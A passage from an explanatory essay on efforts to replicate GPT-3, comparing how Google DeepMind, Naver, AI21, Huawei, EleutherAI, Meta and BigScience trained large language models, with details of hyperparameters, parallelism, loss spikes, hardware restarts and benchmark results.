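$$e' = \left(1 - \eta\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\right)e.$$

When $\eta\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is greater than 2, the factor in front of $e$ is below −1, so each update overshoots the target by more than the last. But the growing swings also change the parameters. With a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two updates. The parameters then settle where $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11.

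A spike like this ends without intervention. Researchers still don't know whether spikes in large models have the same cause, so Google's team was treating the spikes without knowing what caused them.

Loss spikes still interrupt large training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that training of its 375-billion-parameter model normally restarted from the latest checkpoint after a spike, but 40 times it had to go back further. At one point the software restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, and training got past the problem only when it restarted from a checkpoint 500 updates earlier.

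### Seven months against twelve

The lags in the table all start from the GPT-3 paper, but the four developers did not all start work then.

DeepMind had started before May 2020. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon afterwards for AI safety research, and that GPT-3 later added an "organizational push". Counted from the start of that work, Gopher took perhaps a year, about as long as the others took after May 2020. Irving may also have brought useful experience from OpenAI, much as some of the laboratories Collins studied learned to build lasers by hiring someone who had worked with one, but his remark to Cottier does not show whether he did.

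Naver began investing in very large models later, in the second half of 2020, according to the head of its AI laboratory. Its supercomputer started work that October, and Naver announced the 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA seven months later, on 25 May 2021. Gopher's lag behind the GPT-3 paper was also seven months. At the speed of the 82-billion-parameter version, training the larger one on 300 billion tokens would have taken 67 days. Naver probably used the remaining time to prepare data, run tests and train the smaller versions, though it has not published a schedule.

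AI21 had less money and rented its computing power. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that it trained on a public cloud service, which the company did not name. Lieber and colleagues do not identify the GPUs either. Nvidia estimates that training such a model would take about six weeks on 800 A100s and between four and five months on 800 V100s. Training for "many months" would therefore be normal on V100s, but if AI21 used A100s, it must have lost a lot of time to slow or interrupted training.

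PanGu-α's lag is uncertain. Cottier guessed that training ended in October 2020, but Zeng and colleagues list web pages collected up to December 2020 among the training data. Training more likely ended between then and April 2021, when they published their paper. Gopher may therefore have been the first of the four to finish training.

PanGu-α may also have been unfinished. The figure of about 40 billion training tokens comes from the paper's loss plot, but its table of settings lists 130,000 updates of 2,048 sequences and another 130,000 of 1,024. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that would be about 409 billion tokens. The table may describe a planned run and the plot only its first tenth. In September 2021, Kim and colleagues still called the training "on-going".

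Zeng and colleagues call their models under-trained because the loss was still falling when they stopped training. They report benchmark scores only for the two smaller models. PanGu-α shows that Huawei could run a 207-billion-parameter model by early 2021, but not that the company had matched GPT-3.

Labs' priorities also affected when they finished their models. Google had chips and software like DeepMind's, but Cottier estimates that it finished PaLM about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, eleven months later than Gopher. PaLM was nearly twice Gopher's size, which accounts for some of the difference, but Cottier attributes most of it to Google being less interested in scaling up language models at the time. That eleven-month gap is about twice the one between Gopher and the models built on the American code.

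Staff may have mattered more than any of this. The Gopher paper has 80 authors, including James Bradbury and Tom Hennigan, who are listed first among the creators of JAX and Haiku, respectively. DeepMind could write its own training code because it worked with people who had built the tools. AI21's white paper has four authors, and without the free code, a team of about that size would have had to write tensor and pipeline parallelism from scratch before starting, on top of the fixes it needed even with DeepSpeed. The free code probably saved AI21 more time than it could have saved DeepMind, even though DeepMind finished first.

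## EleutherAI: a volunteer group that stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI had no paid staff, unlike AI21 Labs, which used the free American code with a small paid team and rented chips. It began in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord, where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 and give it away. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, and they worked in their spare time. In February 2022, twenty months after the GPT-3 paper, the group released GPT-NeoX-20B. It was the largest dense language model freely available to download at the time, but it had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

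### Free chips of the wrong kind

Leahy still had free access to Google's TPUs from his attempt to copy GPT-2. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were written for Nvidia's GPUs, so the group could not use them at first and built its own training code on Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure Google library for splitting large models. In a light-hearted history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) says the library was a constant struggle and calls the resulting code "horrible". The group used the code to train two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. It regarded them as practice and left them in storage for months before releasing them in March 2021.

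The group also had too few TPUs. It calculated that training a model of that size on them would take more than two years, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*. CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out GPUs, then offered its hardware for free. In return, EleutherAI would publish the model for everyone, including CoreWeave's customers. Leahy told Shevlane that CoreWeave had no machine-learning engineers and wanted the volunteers to find out what hardware such training needed. When EleutherAI announced the deal on 2 January 2021, it expected enough GPUs for a model on GPT-3's scale and hoped to release one as early as August.

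With Nvidia GPUs on the way, the group started GPT-NeoX, a new program built on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Meanwhile, some members used the spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a third program, written in Google's JAX. They released the model in June 2021. It scored 68.3% on the word-prediction test LAMBADA, against 69.3% for the OpenAI model believed to have 6.7 billion parameters, and did slightly better than that model on some other tests. About a year after the GPT-3 paper, volunteers had therefore roughly matched one of its eight models without using Nvidia's or Microsoft's code.

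### The Pile

OpenAI had not released its training text, so the group assembled its own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 825 gibibytes from 22 sources, 14 of which the group had built or extended. It includes research papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Like OpenAI, the group repeated the sources it thought best, so one pass through the Pile covers Wikipedia three times. But filtered web pages from Common Crawl make up only 18% of the Pile, compared with 60% of GPT-3's training text.

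Some of the sources were substitutes for OpenAI's. OpenWebText2 extends the copy of WebText that Gokaslan and Cohen had made for their replication of GPT-2. Books3, which came from a private file-sharing site, replaced OpenAI's book collections and had a similar copyright problem.

Larger labs, including Microsoft and Nvidia, used the Pile before EleutherAI had a large model of its own. AI21 privately confirmed to the group that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile. CoreWeave (2022) reports that Anthropic used it for a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and Meta later reused parts of it for OPT-175B. Collecting text takes many hours of work but little computing power, so volunteers could do it about as well as a company.

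### Adapting OpenAI's settings

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) explains that searching for good hyperparameters at 20 billion parameters was impractical, so the team started from the values in the GPT-3 paper.

| Setting | GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | How the group chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 3.2 million tokens | 3.15 million tokens | copied from GPT-3 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.97 × 10⁻⁴ | interpolated between OpenAI's models of 13 and 175 billion parameters |
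| Adam's β₁ and β₂ | 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.95 | same as GPT-3 |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 1.0 | same as GPT-3 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.01 | tests on smaller models |
| Attention | dense and banded layers alternate | all layers dense | simpler to program |
| Two parts of each layer | one after the other | side by side | taken from GPT-J |

The text of EleutherAI's paper gives the learning rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which cannot be right. OpenAI used 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for its 13-billion-parameter model and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ for its largest, and any value between those must be about ten times higher than the printed one. The configuration file that EleutherAI published with its code has 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. OpenAI published no such file for GPT-3, so readers who suspected a misprint in its paper could not check it this way.

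The file also records how the group handled 16-bit numbers, a detail missing from the GPT-3 paper. The group trained in FP16, although its A100s also supported BF16, and started loss scaling at a factor of 4,096.

Running the two parts of a layer in parallel reduces communication between GPUs. Megatron normally sums results across the GPUs after each part. If both parts start from the same input, each GPU can first add its own two results, leaving only one sum across the GPUs. In the code for GPT-J, this made training 15% faster, with a similar loss early in training.

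The group made a mistake when it carried this design over. Both parts were meant to share one normalisation step, which keeps the numbers entering a layer at a similar scale, but the new code gave each part its own. The group noticed when training was too far along to restart. Its later tests on small models showed no difference in performance, so the mistake probably did no harm.

Copying the hyperparameters saved the group a search that Cottier guesses might have taken two weeks of work, but it did not guarantee good values. Black and colleagues had changed the architecture, the data and the tokenizer, and they write that their hyperparameters were almost certainly no longer optimal and may never have been.

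### Ninety-six GPUs

CoreWeave's cluster for the final run had twelve servers, each with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 20-billion-parameter model takes 320 gigabytes of memory, which would have filled all eight GPUs in a server and left no room for intermediate results. The group therefore combined methods from both packages. It split each layer over two GPUs with Megatron's tensor parallelism and divided the layers into four pipeline stages, so that each server held one copy of the model. ZeRO's first stage then divided the optimizer data among the twelve copies, which reduced the memory needed per GPU from 40 gigabytes to about 12.5.

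EleutherAI found that splitting each layer into two parts and using four pipeline stages worked best on its own hardware. Under Nvidia's published rules, it would have split each layer into more parts before adding pipeline stages. Each copy of the model processed 32 microbatches per update, so by the formula for pipeline idle time, the GPUs' idle time was 3/32, or about 9%, of their useful computing time.

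Each GPU ran at 117 trillion FLOPs a second, or 37.5% of peak. This seems to include the repeated prediction step, which the group had switched on in its configuration file and which brings the count to 8 FLOPs per parameter per token. The planned 150,000 updates come to about 472 billion tokens, so training should have taken

$$\frac{8 \times (20 \times 10^9) \times (472 \times 10^9)}{96 \times (117 \times 10^{12})} \approx 6.7 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}870 \text{ hours}.$$

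Black and colleagues report 1,830 hours. With 6 FLOPs, the estimate would be only 1,400. Without the repeated work, utilisation was therefore about 28%.

That was a respectable speed. Counting the repeated work, Nvidia had reached 43% with a slightly smaller model on 256 A100s. Naver had reached about 27% with a much larger model on 1,024, though its figure may include time lost to breakdowns. The free code let volunteers come fairly close to the speeds of the engineers who had written it, at least on a dozen servers.

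### What the code did not settle

The volunteers began the GPT-NeoX repository in December 2020 and worked on it regularly for more than a year. Black, who did the largest share of the work, told Cottier that Megatron-LM was "really fast" and that he was glad to have it, but he found both packages frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend. EleutherAI (2022) announced the finished model as the end of a "year-long odyssey" that included "aggressively boring debugging".

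EleutherAI spent part of that year waiting for chips during a worldwide shortage. By July 2021, while still waiting, it believed its code could train a model of 175 billion parameters, but it had not yet tested this with a full training run.

When the cluster was nearly ready, its first results were poor. In an account of the following eighteen months, EleutherAI describes two weeks of trial and error with InfiniBand, the fast network between the servers, which the members had not used before. They then started the run without enough storage for all the checkpoints they wanted to keep. Members had to move old checkpoints to another disk by hand, and more than once they forgot, so the disk filled up and the run crashed. After training, a bug in the code that joined the pieces of the split model lowered its test scores. The group published some of these scores before it found the bug, and people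 kept believing the model was worse than it was.

Checking disk space is general computing knowledge that any experienced team would have, not a secret about language models. But a newcomer still has to get such things right, and neither OpenAI's recipe nor the free code took care of them for the group.

Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, told Cottier that the team had already trained several models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and one of 6 billion. Members also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere to learn from them. EleutherAI's members thus had the kind of personal contact that Collins's laser builders had relied on and the students who copied GPT-2 had lacked, though Biderman does not say which decisions it affected.

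She also said that they had tested less than they should have, because computing time was short, and "probably got a bit lucky". Besides the 1,830 hours of training, the project used the equivalent of another 920 hours on the cluster for scaling, testing and evaluation, or about one hour for every two of training. Cottier assumes that a large project of this kind normally spends about two hours on such work for every hour of training. One successful run cannot show how often a team with the same code and experience would have failed.

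### Why 20 billion?

GPT-NeoX-20B was clearly weaker than GPT-3. Without examples, it scored 72.0% on LAMBADA, against 75.2% for OpenAI's largest model, and 25.9% on TriviaQA's quiz questions, against 40.9%. Cottier counts the project as a failed replication because the model was smaller and performed significantly worse. He regards access to compute as the main obstacle. Black at first largely agreed, telling him that with more GPUs from CoreWeave the group "probably could have" replicated GPT-3, but after reading a draft of Cottier's work he put the chance at 40 to 50%.

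The group's training speed supports the view that compute was the limit. At that speed, 96 A100s would have taken about fourteen months to train a model of GPT-3's size on 300 billion tokens. Finishing in 76 days, as the 20-billion-parameter model did, would have required about 550 A100s.

In one passage, Cottier puts the compute EleutherAI used at 9.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which is about a third of GPT-3's total, but he mistakenly calls it roughly three times that total. The usual formula of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token gives a lower figure of 5.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 18% of GPT-3's compute.

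A former participant disputes that the group stopped for lack of compute, saying that many members chose not to race ahead. The group did worry about the dangers of advanced AI. In their paper, Black and colleagues defend releasing the model partly by arguing that the companies pushing hardest to advance AI already had stronger models, so the release would do little to speed them up. They also urge anyone thinking of advancing the frontier to consider carefully what to release. Leahy left to found Conjecture, an AI safety research company that launched in March 2022 and intended to keep dangerous findings private.

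But in 2021 the group described a plan to reach GPT-3's size and a shortage of chips, so reluctance to race is a weak explanation for why the model it began training late that year had 20 billion parameters. It may better explain why the group did not try again with a larger model, although by then there were other reasons. After the release, several leaders left for paid jobs, including Gao, who joined OpenAI, and other active members mostly worked on projects organised elsewhere. By the end of 2022 people could also download a model of GPT-3's size from someone else.

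The group may not have needed 175 billion parameters to match GPT-3. In March 2022, a month after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, DeepMind published a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Cottier used it to calculate that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would have the same predicted loss as GPT-3 with a third of the compute. By the same formula, GPT-NeoX-20B would have needed about 900 billion tokens to reach that loss, nearly twice as many as it was trained on. The group's 96 GPUs could have completed that training in about five months.

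The formula was fitted to DeepMind's data, and two models with the same loss can still differ on particular tests. Even so, the calculation suggests that the GPT-3 paper made replication look more expensive than it had to be. The paper gave EleutherAI a target size it could not afford, when a much smaller model trained for longer might have come close to GPT-3.

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. It still maintains the GPT-NeoX code but now mainly studies how language models learn and behave.

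## Meta's OPT-175B: a declared replication and its logbook

Meta had the chips that EleutherAI lacked, and in the autumn of 2021 it gave a small team of engineers about a thousand A100s for three months to train a model of GPT-3's full size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that their primary goal was to replicate GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta let researchers apply for access to the resulting model, OPT-175B. It also released smaller models, the training code and a 114-page logbook of the team's dated notes on failures, decisions and changes.

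Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, later gave several talks about the project. Teague (2022) took notes on one of them in *Has It Trained Yet?* and writes that Meta was apparently the first large language model developer to publish such a log. The log is unusually good evidence of what a lab still had to work out even with OpenAI's recipe and Nvidia's code.

### What Meta copied and what it changed

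Zhang and colleagues write that they largely followed GPT-3's design and settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability.

| Setting | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, width and attention heads | 96, 12,288 and 96 | the same |
| Function in the feed-forward part | GeLU | ReLU |
| Full batch | 3.2 million tokens, growing from 32,000 | 2 million tokens throughout |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
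| Linear rise in learning rate | 375 million tokens | 2,000 updates, or about 4 billion tokens |
| Planned fall in learning rate | cosine-shaped, to 10% by 260 billion tokens | straight line, to 10% by 300 billion tokens |
| Adam's β₁ and β₂ | 0.9 and 0.95 | the same |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | the same |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 1.0, lowered to 0.3 during the run |

At the six smaller sizes that both labs trained, Meta used OpenAI's learning rates unchanged. For the largest model it doubled the rate, although its batch was more than a third smaller. Zhang and colleagues changed batch sizes mostly for computational efficiency, but they give no reason for the higher learning rate. A higher rate makes each update larger, and a smaller batch makes the update's direction less reliable, so both can make divergence more likely. When training diverged, the team mainly responded by lowering the rate.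 OpenAI's rate might therefore have prevented some of the divergences, though only another full-size run could confirm this.

GPT-3's published recipe left out the parameters' starting values, so Meta took them from a script for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in Nvidia's open Megatron-LM code. The script draws the values at random with a standard deviation of 0.006. For the output layers, it divides that deviation by √(2 × 96), or about 14. The rule that Microsoft and Nvidia used for their 530-billion-parameter model gives a similar standard deviation, 0.0052, at GPT-3's width.

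Meta had to put together its own training text. It combined news, stories and books from the data for RoBERTa, an earlier Meta language model, with parts of the Pile and a large collection of Reddit conversations. The total was about 180 billion tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens meant going through the text 1.7 times on average.

### Sharding instead of a pipeline

Meta took tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM. Instead of pipeline parallelism, it used its own open-source software, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which divides the parameters, gradients and optimizer states among the GPUs much as the third stage of ZeRO does. Zhang and colleagues knew of no other open-source code that could train a GPT-style model of at least 175 billion parameters on Nvidia GPUs without pipeline parallelism.

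With this combination, Meta reached up to 147 trillion FLOPs a second per GPU on 992 A100s, or 47% of peak. In Nvidia's tests, ZeRO's third stage alone had reached 88 trillion on 768 A100s. Tensor parallelism probably accounts for much of the difference. If eight GPUs split each layer, each gathers only an eighth of the parameters but still does its full share of the arithmetic, so it performs eight times as many FLOPs for every byte of parameters it receives.

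Meta AI said this speed was about 17% higher than what Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware. The 17% matches a comparison with Megatron-Turing NLG, which reached 126 trillion operations per second per GPU but was three times as large and ran on more than twice as many GPUs. Nvidia had also measured 140 trillion for GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s, and Meta's speed was only 5% higher than that.

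Cottier's posts are inconsistent about whether Meta also used DeepSpeed. Zhang and colleagues name only FSDP and Megatron-LM as the software that divided the work. According to the project description on RepoMind, their training code, metaseq, began as a copy of fairseq, an older Meta toolkit. A copy of metaseq's introduction on Ecosyste.ms recommends a DeepSpeed program, but for fine-tuning the released models. If DeepSpeed helped Meta train OPT-175B, it probably did so through the published ZeRO method rather than its code.

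### Ten false starts

The team calculated that training would take about 33 days without interruptions, which left almost two months for design and tests. According to Teague, the team spent the first month on about ten false starts. It began with settings from other work in its lab, which had already trained dense models of up to 13 billion parameters. It then tried less weight decay, different clipping limits and values closer to GPT-3's, and often went back to the previous configuration.

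A bug in the tensor-parallel code wasted some of these runs, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of lecture notes that uses the logbook as its main example. The bug may have come from Nvidia's code, or Meta may have introduced it while adapting that code for its own program. The GPT-3 paper could not have helped Meta with this bug. Meta might have caught it with a simple test that runs a small model whole, runs it again split across GPUs, and checks that the results agree.

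Early small-scale tests were more useful for checking the training text. The engineers ran what they called "kitchen-sink" tests on a smaller model and found serious problems with their data before they started the expensive run. At 1.3 billion parameters, some parts of the Pile seemed to cause sudden jumps in gradient size, so the team left those parts out. OpenAI's recipe could not have replaced this work because Meta did not have OpenAI's training text.

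### Runs 11 and 12

Run 11 was the first attempt at full-scale training, with the settings that the team thought most likely to work. The engineers had to stop and restart it several times. They lowered the clipping limit and replaced GeLU with ReLU, a simpler function that turns every negative number into zero. They also switched from position embeddings based on fixed waves to learned ones. GPT-3 had inherited learned position embeddings from GPT-2, so the team had arrived by trial and error at a choice already in the recipe, although the change to ReLU took them further from it.

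After watching the loss and other measurements, the team abandoned run 11 and started run 12, the final run. By then the team had no time for broad tuning and followed other groups' published settings as closely as it could, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. The finished recipe uses OpenAI's values for β₂, weight decay and the initial clipping limit.

Starting from the settings in the GPT-3 paper's table would probably have saved part of that first month. The team had the table from the beginning, but it also had settings that had worked for its own smaller models, and it could not easily test which would work at 175 billion parameters.

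### When the loss scale collapsed

Run 12 diverged repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when it did, the loss-scaling factor tended to crash towards zero and the outputs of the model's last layer to grow suddenly.

The software cuts the factor whenever a gradient overflows, so repeated overflows keep lowering it. A factor below 1 shrinks the gradients instead of enlarging them, and more of the small ones become zero. The collapse could therefore make training worse, but it may have begun as a symptom of growing numbers in the last layer, which could have caused both the overflows and the divergence.

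The team's usual remedy was to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there with a lower learning rate. It looked for a checkpoint at which the loss-scaling factor was still at least 1, and after which the last layer's values shrank instead of growing without limit. The team therefore ended up repeatedly adjusting the learning rate by hand instead of lowering it in a straight line as planned. A table of training settings from Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, lists OPT's schedule as "manual decay".

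Early in the run, the engineers also found that lowering the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 made training more stable. Because Adam already divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, the lower limit mostly stops an unusual batch from having much more influence than the others, rather than simply making every update smaller. DeepMind had made the same change for Gopher but published it only in December 2021, after Meta's run had begun, so Meta had to find it for itself.

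Other changes had mixed results. Resetting the loss-scaling factor ended some divergences but not all. The team briefly replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, which uses no running averages, but switched back when the loss soon stopped improving. Moving to a newer version of Megatron partway through the run worked better. It slowed the growth of the numbers inside the model and made training faster. The free code thus helped with instability, but only after Nvidia had improved it.

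The GPT-3 paper was no help with these divergences. Training in the BF16 number format, which needs no loss scaling, might have prevented part of the problem. Meta's A100s supported BF16, but Zhang's team used FP16, which was an oversight according to Teague's notes. Ascend's table lists FP16 for GPT-3 and OPT, but BF16 for Gopher, PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG. OpenAI's V100s did not support BF16, but Meta had the choice and would have done better not to follow GPT-3 here.

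The divergences might still have occurred with BF16, since Google used that format for PaLM and had loss spikes all the same.

### Over a hundred restarts

Hardware failures interrupted the run even more often. Zhang and colleagues report that they caused at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 servers over about two months. From the difference, they estimate that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. In total, the run restarted about every 14 hours.

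To restart a run manually, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty servers, took them out of use and resumed from the last checkpoint. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes typical entries from the logbook, such as "We need to swap out 68" and "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". The label 12.52a apparently refers to the fifty-second or later continuation of run 12. The team had learned during run 11 to keep a few GPUs in reserve. It had 1,024 and trained on 992, which would leave four servers of eight GPUs as spares.

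Neither OpenAI's paper nor the free training code could prevent machines from failing. The team rented the cluster from a cloud provider, apparently Microsoft, and Zhang said that the team had no access to parts of the hardware and software. Better automation would have reduced the human work. When Meta later trained Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model, on about 16,000 newer GPUs, it had 419 failures in 54 days, and automation handled 99% of them, according to talk slides on sam.onl (2026). Per GPU per day, OPT-175B had about three and a half times as many restarts as Llama 3 had failures, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of problem.

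### Thirty-three days in two months

Cottier's figure for OPT-175B's training time is 33 days, yet training began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022. The 33 days are how long the run would have taken if the whole cluster had worked at full speed without a break. *OPT 175B* gives the total compute as 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. On 1,024 GPUs at Meta's best speed, that takes

$$\frac{4.3 \times 10^{23}}{1{,}024 \times (147 \times 10^{12})} \approx 2.86 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 33 \text{ days}.$$

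Training OPT-175B would take 34 days on the 992 GPUs Meta used. Meta's compute total is larger than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs because it seems to include the repeated prediction step. Counting that step, at 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, gives 4.2 × 10²³. Excluding the repeated step, Meta's utilisation was about 35%, almost the same as in Nvidia's test of GPT-3.

The start and end dates span 63 days, but Zhang has said the run lasted 56. Dividing 33 days by these two figures gives the outside estimate of 52 to 59% uptime. The extra week may be the time spent on run 11, since counting back 56 days from the end of training gives 11 November, six days after the start.

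"Uptime" is a slightly misleading word for this percentage, because the GPUs were probably running for more than 59% of the time. The calculation assumes that each GPU always ran at 147 trillion FLOPs a second, the highest rate Zhang and colleagues report. It also counts only the updates that led to the final model, which leaves out the work discarded when the loss diverged and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

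The other 23 to 30 days were expensive. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If hardware restarts had caused the whole delay, each would have added five to seven hours on average, but divergences and slower running caused some of it.

Meta's 33 days are close to Nvidia's earlier estimate of 34 for GPT-3, so a lab could accurately predict the ideal training time from public information, but not the delays.

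### Why small tests misled the team

Zhang said the hardest part of the project was the problems that appeared only at scale. Many of them, including instability, were difficult to reproduce in smaller models, so the team could not simply find a fault in a small model and apply the fix to the full-size run. According to the programme of @Scale, an engineering conference, the topics of another of her talks included the limits of transferring results from small experiments.

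Settings that worked well for small models did not always suit the large one. The team was also surprised to find that the best settings appeared to differ between V100 and A100 GPUs. If so, even a full copy of OpenAI's recipe might have needed changes, because OpenAI had trained on V100s and Meta used A100s.

The team also trained a model with 66 billion parameters, which needed several restarts and was even less stable than the one with 175 billion, so instability did not simply increase with size. The outcome of a run at an intermediate size would therefore not have reliably predicted whether the full run would succeed.

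The team had too little computing time to test each choice separately. Fu (2023), summarizing Zhang's talk for a Stanford mailing list in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, gives this as the reason the experiments look "rather haphazard". Teague reports that the engineers made most decisions by debate, not through a formal series of experiments. They often changed something, saw the run recover and carried on, without learning whether the change had been necessary.

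Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier papers left such details out for the same reason. A lab that cannot show which of its changes helped may prefer not to publish any of them. This may explain the omissions in the GPT-3 paper, even if OpenAI hid nothing. The same uncertainty limits what a later team could learn from Meta's logbook, because Meta's engineers did not know which details of their model mattered, much as Collins's laser builders did not know which details of the electrodes mattered.

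The released code, metaseq, supplies some of what is missing from the written account. Zhang and colleagues call it the "final source of truth" for many details, including ones they considered standard practice or forgot to mention. But the code cannot show how the engineers judged from a few plotted curves that a run was in trouble.

Staff may have brought some of that judgement from earlier jobs. According to the biography in Fu's announcement, Zhang had worked at OpenAI before joining Meta, on scaling systems for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. That work differs from training a language model, but experience of running large systems may still have been useful.

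### Did it match GPT-3?

Meta tested OPT-175B on 16 language tasks from the GPT-3 paper, using OpenAI's prompts where possible. Without examples in the input, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of them. On three others, both families of models gave erratic results, and on a test of word meanings called WiC, OPT did better. That leaves two tasks on which OPT did worse, a set of hard science questions (ARC Challenge) and a reading test (MultiRC). Zhang and colleagues write that it did worse on three, but they name only these two.

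Zhang and colleagues left MultiRC and WiC out of their averages because each seemed to favour one of the models systematically. They had good reason to distrust the MultiRC result, because they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score when they tested GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's online service. Their method of testing probably differed from OpenAI's. On the other 14 tasks, OPT's average was close to GPT-3's when the prompts contained no examples.

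The results are less clear for prompts with examples, although learning from a few examples was GPT-3's main selling point. In the text of its paper, Meta calls the two models' averages similar, but in the caption to the same results it writes that OPT "lags behind". The 16 tasks also leave out LAMBADA and TriviaQA, where GPT-3 had done especially well.

In some further tests, OPT-175B was clearly better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech but also clearly more likely to produce toxic text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training text contributed to both.

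Cottier at first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication, mainly because of the benchmark averages. Others objected that people who had used both OPT and GPT-3 often found OPT much worse. That impression may be partly unfair, since OpenAI had changed GPT-3 considerably by 2022, while Meta's main comparison used the scores published in 2020. But some users also preferred GPT-NeoX-20B to OPT, and improvements to GPT-3 cannot explain that. Cottier later wrote that he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication if he were starting again.

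The users' reports are anecdotes, but OPT's weaker results when prompted with examples support them. Meta showed that it could complete a training run of GPT-3's size, and its model came close to GPT-3 on many standard tests, but it is doubtful that the model was equally useful. If OPT was worse, the training text is one plausible reason, because it was the largest part of OpenAI's recipe that Meta could not copy. The repeated changes to the learning rate may also have done some harm.

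## BigScience's BLOOM: unstable trial runs, then 176 billion parameters

In the autumn of 2021, during Meta's false starts, an open research collaboration called BigScience was training a trial model of 104 billion parameters that kept diverging. The following spring, BigScience began training BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and had far less trouble than Meta. It published its settings, logs and notes for both runs, so outsiders can see what it changed between them.

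BigScience began when the French state gave it computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, led the work. More than 1,200 people registered as participants, according to *BLOOM* (2024), the project's main paper, and hundreds of them contributed to something the project released. A much smaller group did the engineering. It included more than half a dozen full-time Hugging Face employees, according to the company's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*.

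BigScience wanted a model that could handle 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, rather than a copy of GPT-3. But it used GPT-3's basic design, peak learning rate, Adam settings, gradient clipping limit and weight decay.

### Help from Microsoft and Nvidia

BigScience used Megatron-DeepSpeed, which Microsoft had made by combining its own pipeline parallelism and ZeRO with Nvidia's tensor parallelism. Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers also spent "many weeks" on the project's needs and gave advice before and during training, while Nvidia's Megatron team answered many questions. Hugging Face names six outsiders as the project's "engineering foundation": Olatunji Ruwase, Jeff Rasley and Samyam Rajbhandari, who had worked on DeepSpeed; Deepak Narayanan and Jared Casper, who had worked on Megatron; and Rémi Lacroix, from the team that ran Jean Zay.

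Microsoft's staff also wrote code for BigScience. Ruwase wrote the software that let BLOOM train in BF16, and *BLOOM*, the preprint of the project's paper by Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, lists him as a major contributor. The change record *Fix curriculum learning support* shows that Conglong Li added code to BigScience's version of the package. His code started training on short passages and gradually lengthened them, a method that Li, Zhang and He had proposed in *Curriculum Learning* for avoiding divergence. Hugging Face's account mentions only advice from Nvidia's engineers.

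BLOOM is therefore weak evidence of what a team could do with the published code alone. Without Ruwase, BigScience would have had to write the BF16 software itself, find another way to use the format or go back to FP16, which had just failed. BigScience's contact with the toolmakers resembles the visits and phone calls of Collins's laser builders, but much of the help it received ended up as code that other labs could download.

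### The 104-billion-parameter trial

According to *Train 8*, its specification for the trial, BigScience wanted to encounter the instabilities of a very large model early, while it was still developing features for the final one. It never intended to finish the run. The team had already trained a 13-billion-parameter model. It now started with Megatron's unmodified GPT-2 design and made the model unusually wide because it expected that to cause problems. The model had a width of 16,384 and only 32 layers, a width-to-depth ratio of 512, when 150 to 200 was normal for Nvidia's models.

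The trial ran on older GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory, probably V100s, so it had to use FP16. The model's parameters and training state took up 1,872 gigabytes, which would have fit in 20 pipeline stages. But its 32 layers do not divide evenly into 20 stages, so the team used 32 stages and 128 GPUs for each copy of the model, which provided more than twice the memory it needed.

At first, no run got past the first few thousand updates. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a guide that draws on the trial, blames the parameters' random starting values. Megatron's default standard deviation was 0.02, which is too large for such a wide model. Each number that comes out of a matrix multiplication is a sum of $H$ products, where $H$ is the width. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and the parameters a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the sum has a typical size of

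$$\sigma\sqrt{H}.$$

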